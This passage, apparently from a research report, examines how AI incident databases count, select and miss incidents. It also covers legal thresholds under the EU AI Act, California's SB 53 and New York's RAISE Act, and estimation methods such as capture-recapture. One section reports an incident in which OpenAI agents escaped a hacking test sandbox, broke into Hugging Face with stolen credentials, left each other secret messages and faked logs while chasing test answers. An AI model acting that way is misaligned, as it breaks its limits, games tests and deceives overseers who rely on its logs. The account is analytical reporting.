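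Some AI systems fail repeatedly in the same way, and a record for each failure could overwhelm the database. The AIID therefore uses the term *variant* for a separate event that involves the same AI system as a known incident, with substantially similar causes and harms. Editors may still open a full incident if treating the event as a variant would hide something important, such as a different victim or official response. They could therefore record a hundred similar failures of one product as one incident with variants or as several incidents, depending on how distinct the failures seem to them.

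For campaigns, such as a coordinated fraud, Atherton and McGregor allow one record for the whole operation and another for any single event within it that has its own useful date, victim or consequence. Editors link the records and may use the same article for both. This is sensible for people who look up cases, but anyone who adds up the records as separate harms will count some victims twice.

An invented example shows how much the number of incidents can depend on the counting rule. In March, a gang uses a clone of a bank manager's voice to phone the bank's customers, and ten of them lose $10,000 each. Newspapers describe two of the cases in detail. Police arrest the gang in June, and in September the victims sue the company that made the voice-cloning software.

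| Counting rule | Records |
|---|---|
| The campaign is one incident, and the arrests and lawsuit attach to it (an AIID option) | 1 |
| The campaign has a record, and so do the two well-documented victims (another AIID option) | 3 |
| Each burst of news coverage becomes a record (AIM, if its software fails to match them) | 3 |
| Each victim is one incident | 10 |

Ten people lost $100,000 in total under every rule, but the average loss per record is $100,000 under the first rule and $10,000 under the last. The counting unit therefore affects apparent severity as well as frequency. The two counts of three also cover different things, one a campaign and two of its victims, the other a crime, an arrest and a lawsuit.

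AIM can split the story by date because its software collects articles about an event for only four days. The OECD chose this window to capture the peak of coverage, and acknowledges that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The comparison with existing summaries may catch some of these, but articles about a lawsuit in September differ considerably from articles about a fraud in March. Stories that stay in the news for months will tend to gain the most extra records. These are often about famous companies, which the databases already overrepresent.

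The four-day window does not explain every duplicate. The two AIM records that seem to describe the same fatal overdose are only a day apart. The second appears to be a round-up of several cases, so it does not match any single event well.

Sidhu and colleagues list how to define and count AI incidents as an open problem. Nobody has agreed when an incident begins and ends, whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, or how to count harm that one model does to many people across separate deployments. The last difficulty is peculiar to software, because one change to a chatbot can affect millions of conversations in an afternoon, whereas a faulty car part injures people one crash at a time.

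### Pooling three databases into 9,001 incidents

Researchers who combine the databases have to decide again what counts as an AI incident and what counts as a single incident. Allmendinger and colleagues used the AIID's records as of 1 September 2026 and those of AIAAIC and AIM as of a week later. They published their full instructions, so readers can follow how they got from these records to 9,001 incidents.

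They first joined records that shared an AIID number or a link to the same article. A language model then screened every AIM event that no AIID or AIAAIC record covered, and kept it only if harm had occurred and AI had contributed to it. Next, software grouped records into candidate clusters if their dates were within 45 days of each other and their titles and summaries shared enough distinctive words. A language model then divided each cluster into incidents.

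Human editors had already judged records from the AIID and AIAAIC to be separate, so the model could not merge two of these records while dividing a cluster. Instead, it compared likely duplicates pair by pair. Whenever it classified two records as the same, two further runs repeated the comparison without access to the first result, and the final decision followed the majority of the three results.

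Screening and merging had a large effect. AIM listed 9,218 incidents in the spring of 2026, but only 6,129 of the pooled incidents appear only in AIM. Roughly a third of AIM's listed incidents therefore seem to have been either duplicates or, in Allmendinger and colleagues' judgment, not incidents. The true proportion may be higher, since AIM kept growing until September.

The model is instructed to keep records separate when a match is uncertain. Allmendinger and colleagues reason that a wrong merge erases an incident, while a missed merge leaves a duplicate. This choice is defensible, but it raises the total. The 45-day limit probably raises it too. By their definition, a later lawsuit belongs to the original incident, but if AIM recorded the harm in March and the lawsuit in September, the two would not normally fall into the same cluster. Such gaps are common. Where Allmendinger and colleagues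 knew both when a harm began and the date of its record, the median delay was 117 days. The total of 9,001 therefore probably somewhat overstates the number of distinct recorded incidents, though it is surely far below the number of harms.

Leftover duplicates could also affect the study's main result, that companies never disclosed the relevant type of risk for half of the incidents that could be checked. Harms that lead to lawsuits generate later news, which makes duplicates more likely. They also cost companies money, which makes disclosure to investors more likely. The duplicates may therefore be mostly of incidents whose risk was disclosed, in which case the true share of undisclosed ones would be a little above half.

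### Legal thresholds

A legal duty to report is also an inclusion criterion. Companies do not have to report events below the legal threshold, so even a perfectly kept official register would omit those events.

The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition mainly concerns harm that has occurred and does not cover near misses. The clause on fundamental rights has no qualifier such as "serious", so on the wording alone a single unlawful rejection by a hiring system might count.

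Article 73 of the Act gives providers of high-risk systems two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten to report a death and 15 to report most other serious incidents. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Article 73 reports go to the authorities, not the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note, so researchers cannot simply add them to the press-based databases.

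California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models and has a much narrower term, the *critical safety incident*. It has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
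- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens within an evaluation that aims to elicit such behaviour.

An analysis by the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers have 15 days to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to the law firm O'Melveny, members of the public may also report, and large developers that break the law face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

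New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adopts California's definition. An earlier version of the act set the threshold at death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. Because the definitions now match, researchers could in principle combine the two states' figures, but both will omit the same events.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The first prominent test of California's threshold came in July 2026. On the 16th, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said that agents built on two of its models had done it, as Arnold and Llerena recount in a commentary first published by Lawfare.

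OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters off and no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the one internal service that fetched software from outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, then used stolen credentials, among other means, to get into Hugging Face. OpenAI says the models were looking for the answers to the test.

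This event could qualify for all three public databases under their written criteria. It was specific and public, it would not have happened without the AI agents, and another company suffered an intrusion into its servers. The AIID's exclusion for failures that stay inside testing does not apply, because these agents got out.

California officials reached a different conclusion under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the outlet that the law was not meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. In these remarks, neither said which requirement the hack failed to meet. According to KQED, the hack was not reportable because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or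 cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the type of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The lack of deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage rules out the first three categories. The fourth is less clear, because it requires no injury and there was deception. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The fourth category exempts evaluations that aim to elicit deception of the developer, but OpenAI's aimed to measure hacking. Officials could argue that the two aims are hard to separate in a test with the safeguards off, or that the episode did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The law sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the outcome depends largely on who makes that judgement.

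A count of critical safety incidents is therefore a poor guide to how often developers lose control of their models. A count of zero could mean that nothing happened, that nothing crossed the threshold or that companies failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered California's law.

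## Which incidents reach the databases

The public learned of the Hugging Face breach because the two companies announced it and journalists wrote about it. Most cases in the AI incident databases also come from press reports, and researchers who use them usually warn that the databases overrepresent the United States, large companies and dramatic events. Some of these warnings are based on counts and others only on plausible argument, and a few of the counts measure something narrower than readers tend to assume.

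### A few people supply most of the AIID

Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who had sent 4,932 of the AIID's 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. An unknown number of anonymous contributors sent the other 934. Few of the named contributors were close to their average of 40 submissions each. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, which analysed the database as it stood in March 2025, most contributors had submitted a single report and a handful had submitted hundreds. The most prolific were current or former editors.

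This concentration seems to have grown. By May 2024, Daniel Atherton had submitted 149 of the 657 incidents, or 23%, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. By June 2026, the leaderboard listed 825 under his name, more than half of all incidents (eDiscovery Today, 2026). If both figures count the same thing, Atherton submitted roughly four-fifths of the incidents added to the database in those two years. Other people would have submitted some of them if he had not done so first.

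Most contributors happen to read about an event and then submit the article, according to the AIID's correspondence with them. Some also use keyword alerts, searches and translation tools. But most contributors submit very little, so how the typical incident reaches the database depends far more on Atherton's method than on theirs.

Individual submitters' interests can also make a topic look common. In the March 2025 data, seven incidents involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. A small team of editors had submitted many of the reports in this group of police cases, and *From Incidents to Insights* warns that the focus on these cases may result from sampling.

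The number of reports attached to an incident, which ranged from one to 58, has a similar weakness. The designers of the AI Incident Database (AIID) hoped it would indicate public interest. It would if many people each submitted an article about the incidents they cared about, but *From Incidents to Insights* found that a single prolific submitter often adds many reports to one incident. The total therefore depends on that person's effort as well as on the amount of coverage. The study gives no figure for how often this happens, and its account of when submitters stop looking comes from an informal conversation with one of them. Outsiders could measure the effect in the AIID, which publishes a calendar of submissions by day and by submitter, but not in AIAAIC, which does not publish its contributors' names.

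### Why a high American share is hard to interpret

The best available figures by country date from May 2024, when AIAAIC listed 905 incidents. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* counted 424 of them for the United States (46.9%), 59 for the United Kingdom (6.5%), 53 for China (5.9%), 21 for India and 18 for Canada. The AIID had no country field at the time. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a newer study of children's cases, drew on all three large databases but did not code the country.

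An American share of 47% is not proof of bias. American companies build many of the most widely used AI systems, and Americans adopted many of them early, so the country may really have had a large share of the incidents. AIAAIC's country field also covers both where an incident originated and where it mainly had its effects. The same share of records fits very different shares of actual incidents, depending on how much likelier an American incident is to be recorded:

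| How many times as likely an American incident is to enter | True American share |
|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 47% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 18% |
| 10 | 8% |

To choose between these rows, a researcher needs an independent estimate of where AI harm occurs. User location is a crude substitute. Mengesha and colleagues use a figure of about 18% for the American share of ChatGPT users. If incidents were spread around the world as those users are, American ones would be about four times as likely to enter AIAAIC. But many of AIAAIC's incidents involve cars, facial recognition or other systems whose users live elsewhere, so this calculation illustrates the method more than it provides an estimate.

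The figures for India and Canada are more suspicious. India has about 35 times Canada's population but only three more recorded incidents. If the figures were unbiased, Canadians would have suffered about 30 times more incidents per person than Indians. Canadians may well have used more AI, but a gap that large is hard to explain by use alone. Language is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because both countries have a large English-language press.

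Of the eight outlets that supplied the most AIID reports in 2024, seven were American or British and the other was Reuters, an international agency based in London. *The Guardian* supplied the most, with 143. An outlet's location doesn't show where an incident happened, because a British newspaper also covers events in India, and a contributor may choose an English-language article about an event that a local paper reported first. AIM searches much more widely, but the OECD describes its sources as "reputable international news outlets", which would tend to exclude small local ones.

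Large companies present the same problem as large countries. *From Incidents to Insights* found that 16 big technology companies had developed or deployed the systems involved in 35% of AIID incidents. These companies have billions of users between them, so without usage figures, nobody can tell whether 35% is disproportionate to how much people use their systems.

### Sudden harms and slow ones

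Many researchers expect news-based databases to miss harms that build up slowly or affect society as a whole. Mengesha and colleagues list slow, diffuse and systemic harms among those least likely to be included, but they support this with reasoning and examples rather than measurement. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* likewise lists this gap as a limitation. It adds that every recorded event came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than directly from the child concerned.

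Comparing two collections gives some firmer evidence. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies AIID incidents, put no more than three a year in its category of socioeconomic and environmental harms, which would give at most 33 over eleven years. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the same categories to their pool of all three databases. Among just the 1,901 incidents they could match to company filings, at least 158 fell into this category: 40 involved the centralisation of power, at least 68 involved employment and at least 50 involved the devaluation of economic or cultural work.

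Part of this difference may arise because the two projects used different language models for the sorting. The OECD's definition also explicitly includes violations of labour and intellectual property rights, which should bring more such cases into AIM. Still, the comparison suggests that a harm can be fairly common in the news but almost absent from the AIID. It cannot measure how many socioeconomic harms journalists did not report.

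Chatbot conversations show how a common event can be rare in a database. Chatbots handled self-harm badly in an estimated 4 million American conversations in 2025, but the AIID had only 12 matching records. Six were about individual people, three reported safety tests, and three combined many cases or described a general pattern. Bad replies that users ignore are not newsworthy, and Mengesha and colleagues think these conversations rarely enter a database unless someone is physically harmed.

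### Changing fashions in the news

Journalists' interests also change, which affects comparisons between kinds of harm over time. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024) grouped all AIID reports by similarity of content and compared the groups by period. Robots and self-driving cars were among the most prominent subjects from 2015 to 2018. Reports about robots then fell sharply, and by 2019 the focus had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. Reports about language models and deepfakes surged after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

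The three authors, students who did the analysis for a course, interpret the fall in robot stories as a change in journalists' focus. That is plausible, but contributors had already selected every article the students analysed. The graphs would look the same if contributors lost interest in robots while newspapers kept writing about them.

Chen and colleagues attribute a drop in the number of reports the AIID took in during 2022 to a limitation in data collection, not to a real decline in incidents. This makes 2022 a poor base year. TIME reported that incidents in which malicious actors used AI had risen eightfold since 2022, while those involving misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025. If the eightfold figure comes from AIID data, as seems likely, the low intake of 2022 exaggerates the rise. The misuse of AI for scams has very probably grown a great deal, but the size of the increase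 is uncertain.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) avoids part of this problem by sorting AIM's records into 14 themes and tracking each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise, some decline and some come and go. A general increase in AI news cannot by itself raise every share, so shares are a better measure of what the media emphasise than of which harms are becoming more common. If privacy stories went from 100 out of 1,000 to 150 out of 3,000, their share would halve although their number had risen by half.

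### What companies report themselves

Companies know about failures that never reach a journalist, so their own reports could in principle fill gaps in the databases. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. This figure counts only incidents that the company reported in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which were 33 of the 1,901 matched incidents. It excludes blog posts, statements to newspapers and anything from a private company. OpenAI, for example, is outside the sample, although it is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

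Companies have to tell investors only about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer rarely affects Alphabet's value. The low figure is therefore weak evidence that companies hide incidents, but it does show that these filings are almost useless as a source of incident reports. All 1,901 incidents were also already in a public database, so the figure doesn't measure how many incidents only the company knew about.

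The AIID has had little more success in getting accounts from companies. In 2023, its editors began tagging official responses to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* examined the 163 reports with this tag and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition, which requires the developer or deployer to acknowledge the incident directly and proactively. Most were reactions from other people, or quotations that a journalist or regulator had obtained.

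*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. Several incidents entered the public record at once because one became famous and companies went back to look. This suggests that companies' own records may contain incidents missing from the public record. The paper also argues that New York's RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

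### Does attention raise the counts or does boredom lower them?

Attention helped reveal those breakouts. They were real incidents, so the record became more complete. But a graph of them by date of disclosure would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026 that had little to do with when the models misbehaved.

On the other hand, incidents of a given kind may be underreported once they become common. The first lawyer to cite cases invented by a chatbot made international news, but later cases may not even be covered locally. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, such underreporting probably outweighs the effect of attention, but the report measures neither.

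In a talk at an AI conference in January, the OECD (2026) reported that AIM's incident count is rising, but that incidents make up a stable share of all the AI-related news events the system detects. The count has therefore grown about as fast as AI news in general. Either growing attention to AI or growing use of it could explain this, because a technology that more people use produces more news of every kind, including news about harm. The stable share is some evidence against the idea that editors are dropping stories about AI failures in favour of other AI stories.

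OpenAI's records are weak evidence that AI incidents are underreported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that OpenAI's content-moderation reports and actions rose 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT rose 5.8-fold, so reports and actions per message fell by only about 12%. It also reports that generative AI incidents in the AIID fell by 91% in two years relative to companies' spending on AI models. If failures per use had really fallen that steeply, one might expect a clearer fall in OpenAI's records too. But spending and messages are different measures of use, and OpenAI may have become better at detecting violations.

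### How other fields have measured the problem

*A Closer Look at Reporting Bias in Conflict Event Data* (Weidmann 2016) compares press-based data on violence in Afghanistan with the American military's records. The press was more likely to report an attack if the area had mobile-phone coverage. Anyone who relied on the press alone could therefore have mistaken some of the difference in reporting for a difference in violence. The military's records also have gaps, but those gaps do not depend on whether a witness could phone a reporter.

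The French surge of complaints about Levothyrox followed a similar scare in New Zealand, where the maker of another brand of the same drug had changed its tablets' inactive ingredients. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) reports that the national monitoring centre had received 14 complaints about the drug in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in 18 months, a nearly 2,000-fold rise in the monthly rate. A later study found that, after television coverage of the scare, reports rose particularly for the symptoms named on television. Publicity can therefore change the kind of harm people report as well as the number of reports.

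The sizes of these effects do not carry over to AI, because patients complained to the New Zealand centre directly, whereas an AI incident usually has to interest a journalist first. The Afghan study's design could still be used to settle the dispute about attention. A researcher would take a kind of AI harm that is recorded independently of the press, match its cases one by one to a database, and calculate the share that the database holds in each year. A rising share would mean that attention is inflating the trend, and a falling share would mean that routine failures are increasingly left out.

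Suppose an official register lists 200 crashes in one year and 400 two years later, and the AIID holds 10 of the first group and 12 of the second. The AIID's count rises by 20% while the number of registered crashes doubles, so its share falls from 5% to 3% and it understates the growth in crashes. The compulsory crash reports that Abraham and colleagues compared with the AIID are the closest to such a register. Matching individual crashes and pooling them by year would be more informative than correlating monthly totals, though the numbers might still be too small for a firm answer.

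Most kinds of AI harm have no official register. Srivastava and Sah consider the internal audit data of organisations that deploy AI the most direct way to find out how often systems fail. A chatbot company could grade a random sample of conversations each year by fixed criteria, and researchers could compare the trend with the databases' counts. The comparison may well give different results for different harms. Attention could be raising the count of suicides linked to chatbots in the same year that fading interest lowers the count of invented legal citations, and both sides of the dispute would then be partly right.

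### Three databases treated as one

This kind of selection can affect published findings. *When AI Fails, What Works?*, for example, examines how organisations respond to AI failures, using 9,705 news articles pooled from AIM, the AIID and AIAAIC. The paper notes that the three databases define incidents, harm and risk differently and that this may cause inconsistencies, but it treats them as a "unified corpus" because all three document actual or potential harm.

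A language model extracted the responses described in 6,893 of the articles and assigned 23,994 labels to them. Of these labels, 14,365 fitted an existing MIT classification of ways to reduce AI risk, built from 13 published frameworks. The other 9,629 needed new subcategories, for responses such as court action, fines, withdrawn features and outright denial. The study reports this as a 67% expansion of the classification (9,629 divided by 14,365).

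The new subcategories are a useful result, because a classification drawn only from published frameworks had missed responses such as denial. The 67% figure is much less reliable, because it depends on how often each response appears in the articles. The press is more likely to report a lawsuit or a ban than a quiet software fix, so its coverage will tend to overstate how common legal responses are relative to technical ones.

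The study also counts articles instead of incidents, so a lawsuit that attracts 50 articles can have its responses counted 50 times. The method description does not include a step for merging duplicates between the databases, like the one Allmendinger and colleagues used.

To check its material, the study that reported the 67% figure also collected about 200 articles separately and kept 50. The search covered outlets such as *The Verge*, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, which were already the AIID's three largest sources in 2024. This check can show whether the pooled articles resemble other press coverage, but not whether press coverage reflects what organisations do. The effect of repeated coverage would be easier to measure because the code and data are public. Anyone could group the articles by incident, count each response once per incident and recalculate the 67% figure.

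## Estimating what a database has missed

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many cases a database has missed when there is no official register to check it against. It uses the overlap between two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. Human-rights researchers have since used it to estimate deaths in wars.

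Suppose that list A holds 400 AI incidents, list B holds 300, and 60 incidents are on both. List B then contains 60 of A's 400 incidents, or 15%. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, its 300 entries are 15% of the total:

estimated total = (size of A × size of B) / overlap = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

Together the lists contain 640 different incidents (400 + 300 − 60), so an estimated 1,360 are on neither. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If the overlap had been 50 or 70 instead of 60, as could easily happen by chance, the estimated total would have been 2,400 or about 1,700 instead of 2,000.

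### Three assumptions

The estimate assumes that *both lists cover the same population*. Suppose that 100 of A's incidents are near harms, which B's rules exclude. Those 100 could never have been on B, so they should be left out of the calculation. With actual harms only, the estimate is 300 × 300 / 60 = 1,500. A comparison of the AI Incident Database (AIID) with the OECD's monitor, AIM, would also have to leave out near harms, because only the AIID counts them as incidents.

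*The matching is correct.* If a researcher overlooks 20 of the 60 shared incidents, the estimate rises from 2,000 to 3,000. Allmendinger and colleagues keep records separate when a match is uncertain, so matching errors in their pooled data would also tend to raise the estimate.

*The lists are independent.* An incident's presence on one list must not make it more or less likely to be on the other. This assumption fails badly for databases that rely on the same news. Suppose that there are 2,000 incidents but only 500 reach the press. List A records 80% of those 500, list B records 60%, and neither records anything else. The lists again hold 400 and 300 incidents, but they now share 240, and the formula gives 400 × 300 / 240 = 500, which is the number of incidents in the press. The estimate misses the other 1,500, and the large overlap makes the lists appear to hold 80% and 60% of all incidents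 when they hold 20% and 15%.

When lists specialise in different kinds of case, by contrast, their small overlap makes the estimate too high. Government AI registers may be an example. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared national lists of the AI systems that governments use with international ones. Das and Guha checked 490 possible matches by hand and confirmed 81. They did not estimate totals, but the last column here applies the formula to their counts for four countries, each compared with the same international list.

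| Country | National list | International list | On both | Formula's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 179 | 65 | 48 | 242 |
| France | 120 | 80 | 17 | 565 |
| United Kingdom | 133 | 135 | 6 | 2,993 |
| Netherlands | 1,507 | 168 | 9 | 28,131 |

The assumptions probably fail, because the Dutch government is unlikely to use over 100 times as many AI systems as the Norwegian one. The lists differ in whether a record describes a system, a use or an application, and Das and Guha did not count ambiguous pairs as matches. Both would reduce the overlap between lists and so raise the estimated totals.

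Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite a paper on the method's use in epidemiology but do not apply it. A simple estimate from the AIID and AIM would probably be far too low, for the reason given in the news example.

### Deaths in the Central Mediterranean

Statisticians can relax the assumption of independence if they have more than two lists. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) does this for people who died or went missing while trying to cross the sea between 2014 and 2025. The Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency, had recorded 25,712 of these deaths and disappearances in 1,562 incidents.

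The database records which sources reported each incident. Zens and Sigman sorted these sources into four groups and treated each group as a list. International organisations reported 72% of the recorded incidents, the media 30%, aid and rescue groups 17% and governments 11%.

These lists are not independent, because journalists repeat what officials tell them and all the sources tend to notice a large shipwreck. The model therefore divides incidents into hidden types, called *latent classes*. Each type has its own typical death toll and its own chance of appearing on each list, and the model assumes that the lists are independent only within a type.

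An invented example with two lists shows why this helps. Suppose that there are 1,000 large shipwrecks, which each list has a 60% chance of recording, and 1,000 small ones, which each has a 10% chance of recording:

| Shipwrecks | On list A | On list B | On both | Formula's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 600 | 600 | 360 | 1,000 |
| Small | 100 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| All, without separating them | 700 | 700 | 370 | 1,324 |

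The formula gives the right answer for each type but underestimates the total by a third when the types are mixed. The real study had no labels for the types, so the model had to infer them from the death tolls and from which lists each incident appeared on. This is why it needs more than two lists.

Zens and Sigman estimate that between 31,922 and 41,413 people died in 2,170 to 2,952 incidents (95% credible intervals). On these estimates, the database holds 62–81% of the deaths but only 53–72% of the incidents. Under their model, incidents with few deaths have a slightly over 60% chance of being recorded, and larger ones about 75%. The central estimates imply an average of about 11 deaths per missing incident, compared with 16.5 per recorded incident. Multiplying the number of missing incidents by the recorded average would therefore overstate the missing deaths by about half.

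The results changed little when Zens and Sigman used three or five lists, or divided the period differently. One of the twelve versions gave a somewhat higher range of 34,060 to 45,075 deaths, but it relied on very few overlapping records. These checks cannot test the assumption that the lists are independent within each type. If the media still tend to follow other sources within a type, the true toll is higher than the estimate.

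The estimate is also uncertain because all four lists come from one database, whose staff may not have noted every source. Zens and Sigman expect such omissions to make their estimate of missing incidents too low. In the two-list formula, however, a missed overlap makes the estimate too high, so it is not clear whether the omissions raise or lower the estimate.

The AIID also links each incident to its sources, so researchers could try the same approach, though it would probably work less well. Rescue ships and coast guards learn of shipwrecks without reading about them, while most AIID sources are press articles. Contributors may also stop looking before they find every source, so a court filing may exist even if the record doesn't include one.

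The OECD plans to add public submissions, court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities to AIM. If it labels them by origin, the rulings could serve as a list that depends less on journalists. The estimate would still leave out incidents that had no chance of appearing on any list, such as a biased loan refusal that nobody recognised as biased.

### Bounds on the unrecorded cases

Srivastava and Sah recommend the economist Charles Manski's bounds, which require almost no assumptions about the missing cases. The lower bound is the result if none of the missing cases have the feature in question, and the upper bound is the result if all of them do.

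Suppose that a database holds 400 incidents, of which 100 (25%) caused an injury. The possible share among all incidents depends on how complete the database is:

| Share of incidents recorded | All incidents | Lowest share with injury | Highest share with injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 500 | 20% | 40% |
| 50% | 800 | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 5% | 85% |

The width of the range always equals the unrecorded share, which is 20 percentage points in the first row and 80 in the last. A bigger database therefore narrows the range only if it holds a larger share of the incidents.

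Missing incidents make comparisons even less reliable. If 25% of one company's recorded incidents and 40% of another's caused injury, the second company's true share is certain to be higher only if the database holds more than 87% of each company's incidents. No public AI database is likely to be that complete.

Injuries attract attention, so an analyst might also assume that unrecorded incidents cause injury no more often than recorded ones. This assumption lowers the highest possible share to 25% in every row and narrows the last range to 5–25%. It is reasonable for car crashes but not for harms that build up slowly, which are probably more common among unrecorded cases.

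Calculating the bounds also requires knowing the share of incidents recorded, which is usually unknown. An analyst could estimate it with capture-recapture, but the bounds would then depend on that method's assumptions too. The table instead shows several possible values, which is more honest but leaves the reader with a very wide range.

### Monitoring questions

Mengesha and colleagues use incident records mainly as a minimum and estimate the actual amount of harm from other data. They start with a *monitoring question*, which has four parts. For chatbots and self-harm, these are:

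- **Subject:** conversations between American users and chatbots
- **Opportunity:** the user seeks support regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm
- **Risk event:** the chatbot encourages these, or fails to discourage them
- **Timeframe:** a calendar year, here 2024 compared with 2025

As worded, the question is about the number of conversations, so a bad reply that the user ignored counts as much as one that preceded a suicide. A question about the number of deaths could have a different answer.

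The next step is to estimate harm and exposure separately for each year. Mengesha and colleagues rank the possible evidence in four tiers:

1. *Direct measurement*, such as a compulsory register of crashes.
2. *Proxies*, which means combining several partial sources.
3. *Expert judgement* of a plausible range.
4. *Abstention*, if the experts cannot agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

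The trend then falls into one of five classes. It is *Escalating* if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, *Receding* if both fall, *Mitigating* if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and *Concentrating* if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. It is *Unclassifiable* if the evidence is insufficient to determine the directions.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The AIID's two matching records from 2024 each described one case of harm. The language model that searched the database estimated that the 12 matching records from 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

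Two of the 12 records account for almost all of this total. One concerned a set of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm, and the other a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. Such users are at risk, but the statement did not say that ChatGPT had answered them badly. Counting them as harmed treats exposure as harm, so even 10,014 is not a safe minimum. Mengesha and colleagues' own procedure also requires at least three matches in each year for reporting a trend from a database, and 2024 had only two.

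Their main estimate does not depend on these records. No direct measurement existed, so they combined proxies:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025.
2. They scaled these figures up to cover other chatbots, using shares of web traffic, and took 18% as American. This gave 34 million weekly users at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every month, this gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
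4. From OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that about 60% of replies in such conversations were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Exposure tripled while harm rose about 1.7-fold, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as Mitigating with medium confidence. Their statistical model gives that class a weight of 58.6%, against 31.6% for Unclassifiable and 9.8% for Escalating. These weights allow for errors of up to a factor of 2 in each harm estimate and 1.5 in each exposure estimate, both of which are rough judgements. The Mitigating label can also mislead, because the estimated number of harmful conversations still grew by 1.6 million.

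### How much depends on exposure

The exposure estimate matters a great deal if the errors in harm and exposure are independent, as the model assumes. This table shows the weights that Mengesha and colleagues' formulas give for different growth in exposure, with growth in harm held fixed. The middle row is their published result.

| Growth in exposure | Mitigating | Escalating | Unclassifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
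| 2-fold | 15% | 9% | 76% |
| 3-fold | 59% | 10% | 32% |
| 4-fold | 82% | 5% | 13% |

If exposure had only doubled, the right answer would have been to abstain. If it had grown less than about 1.7-fold, harm per conversation would have risen, and the central estimates would have supported Escalating.

But the errors are not independent, because step 4 calculates harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies. If there were 24 million relevant conversations in 2025, the same method would give 8 million harmful ones and the share would still be 33%, so most errors in the number of users cancel out. The timing of growth within 2025 does affect the share, because more conversations took place late in the year, when the replies were better. With the same number of conversations every month, the share would have been about 40%, still well below 60%.

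The classification depends much more on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI ran them on its own models, using conversations chosen to be challenging, so 60% may be far too high for ordinary conversations. If the tests exaggerated equally in both years, the errors would cancel, but the tests might also overstate the improvement. OpenAI's safeguards had worked less well in long conversations, and several of the best-known suicides followed thousands of messages.

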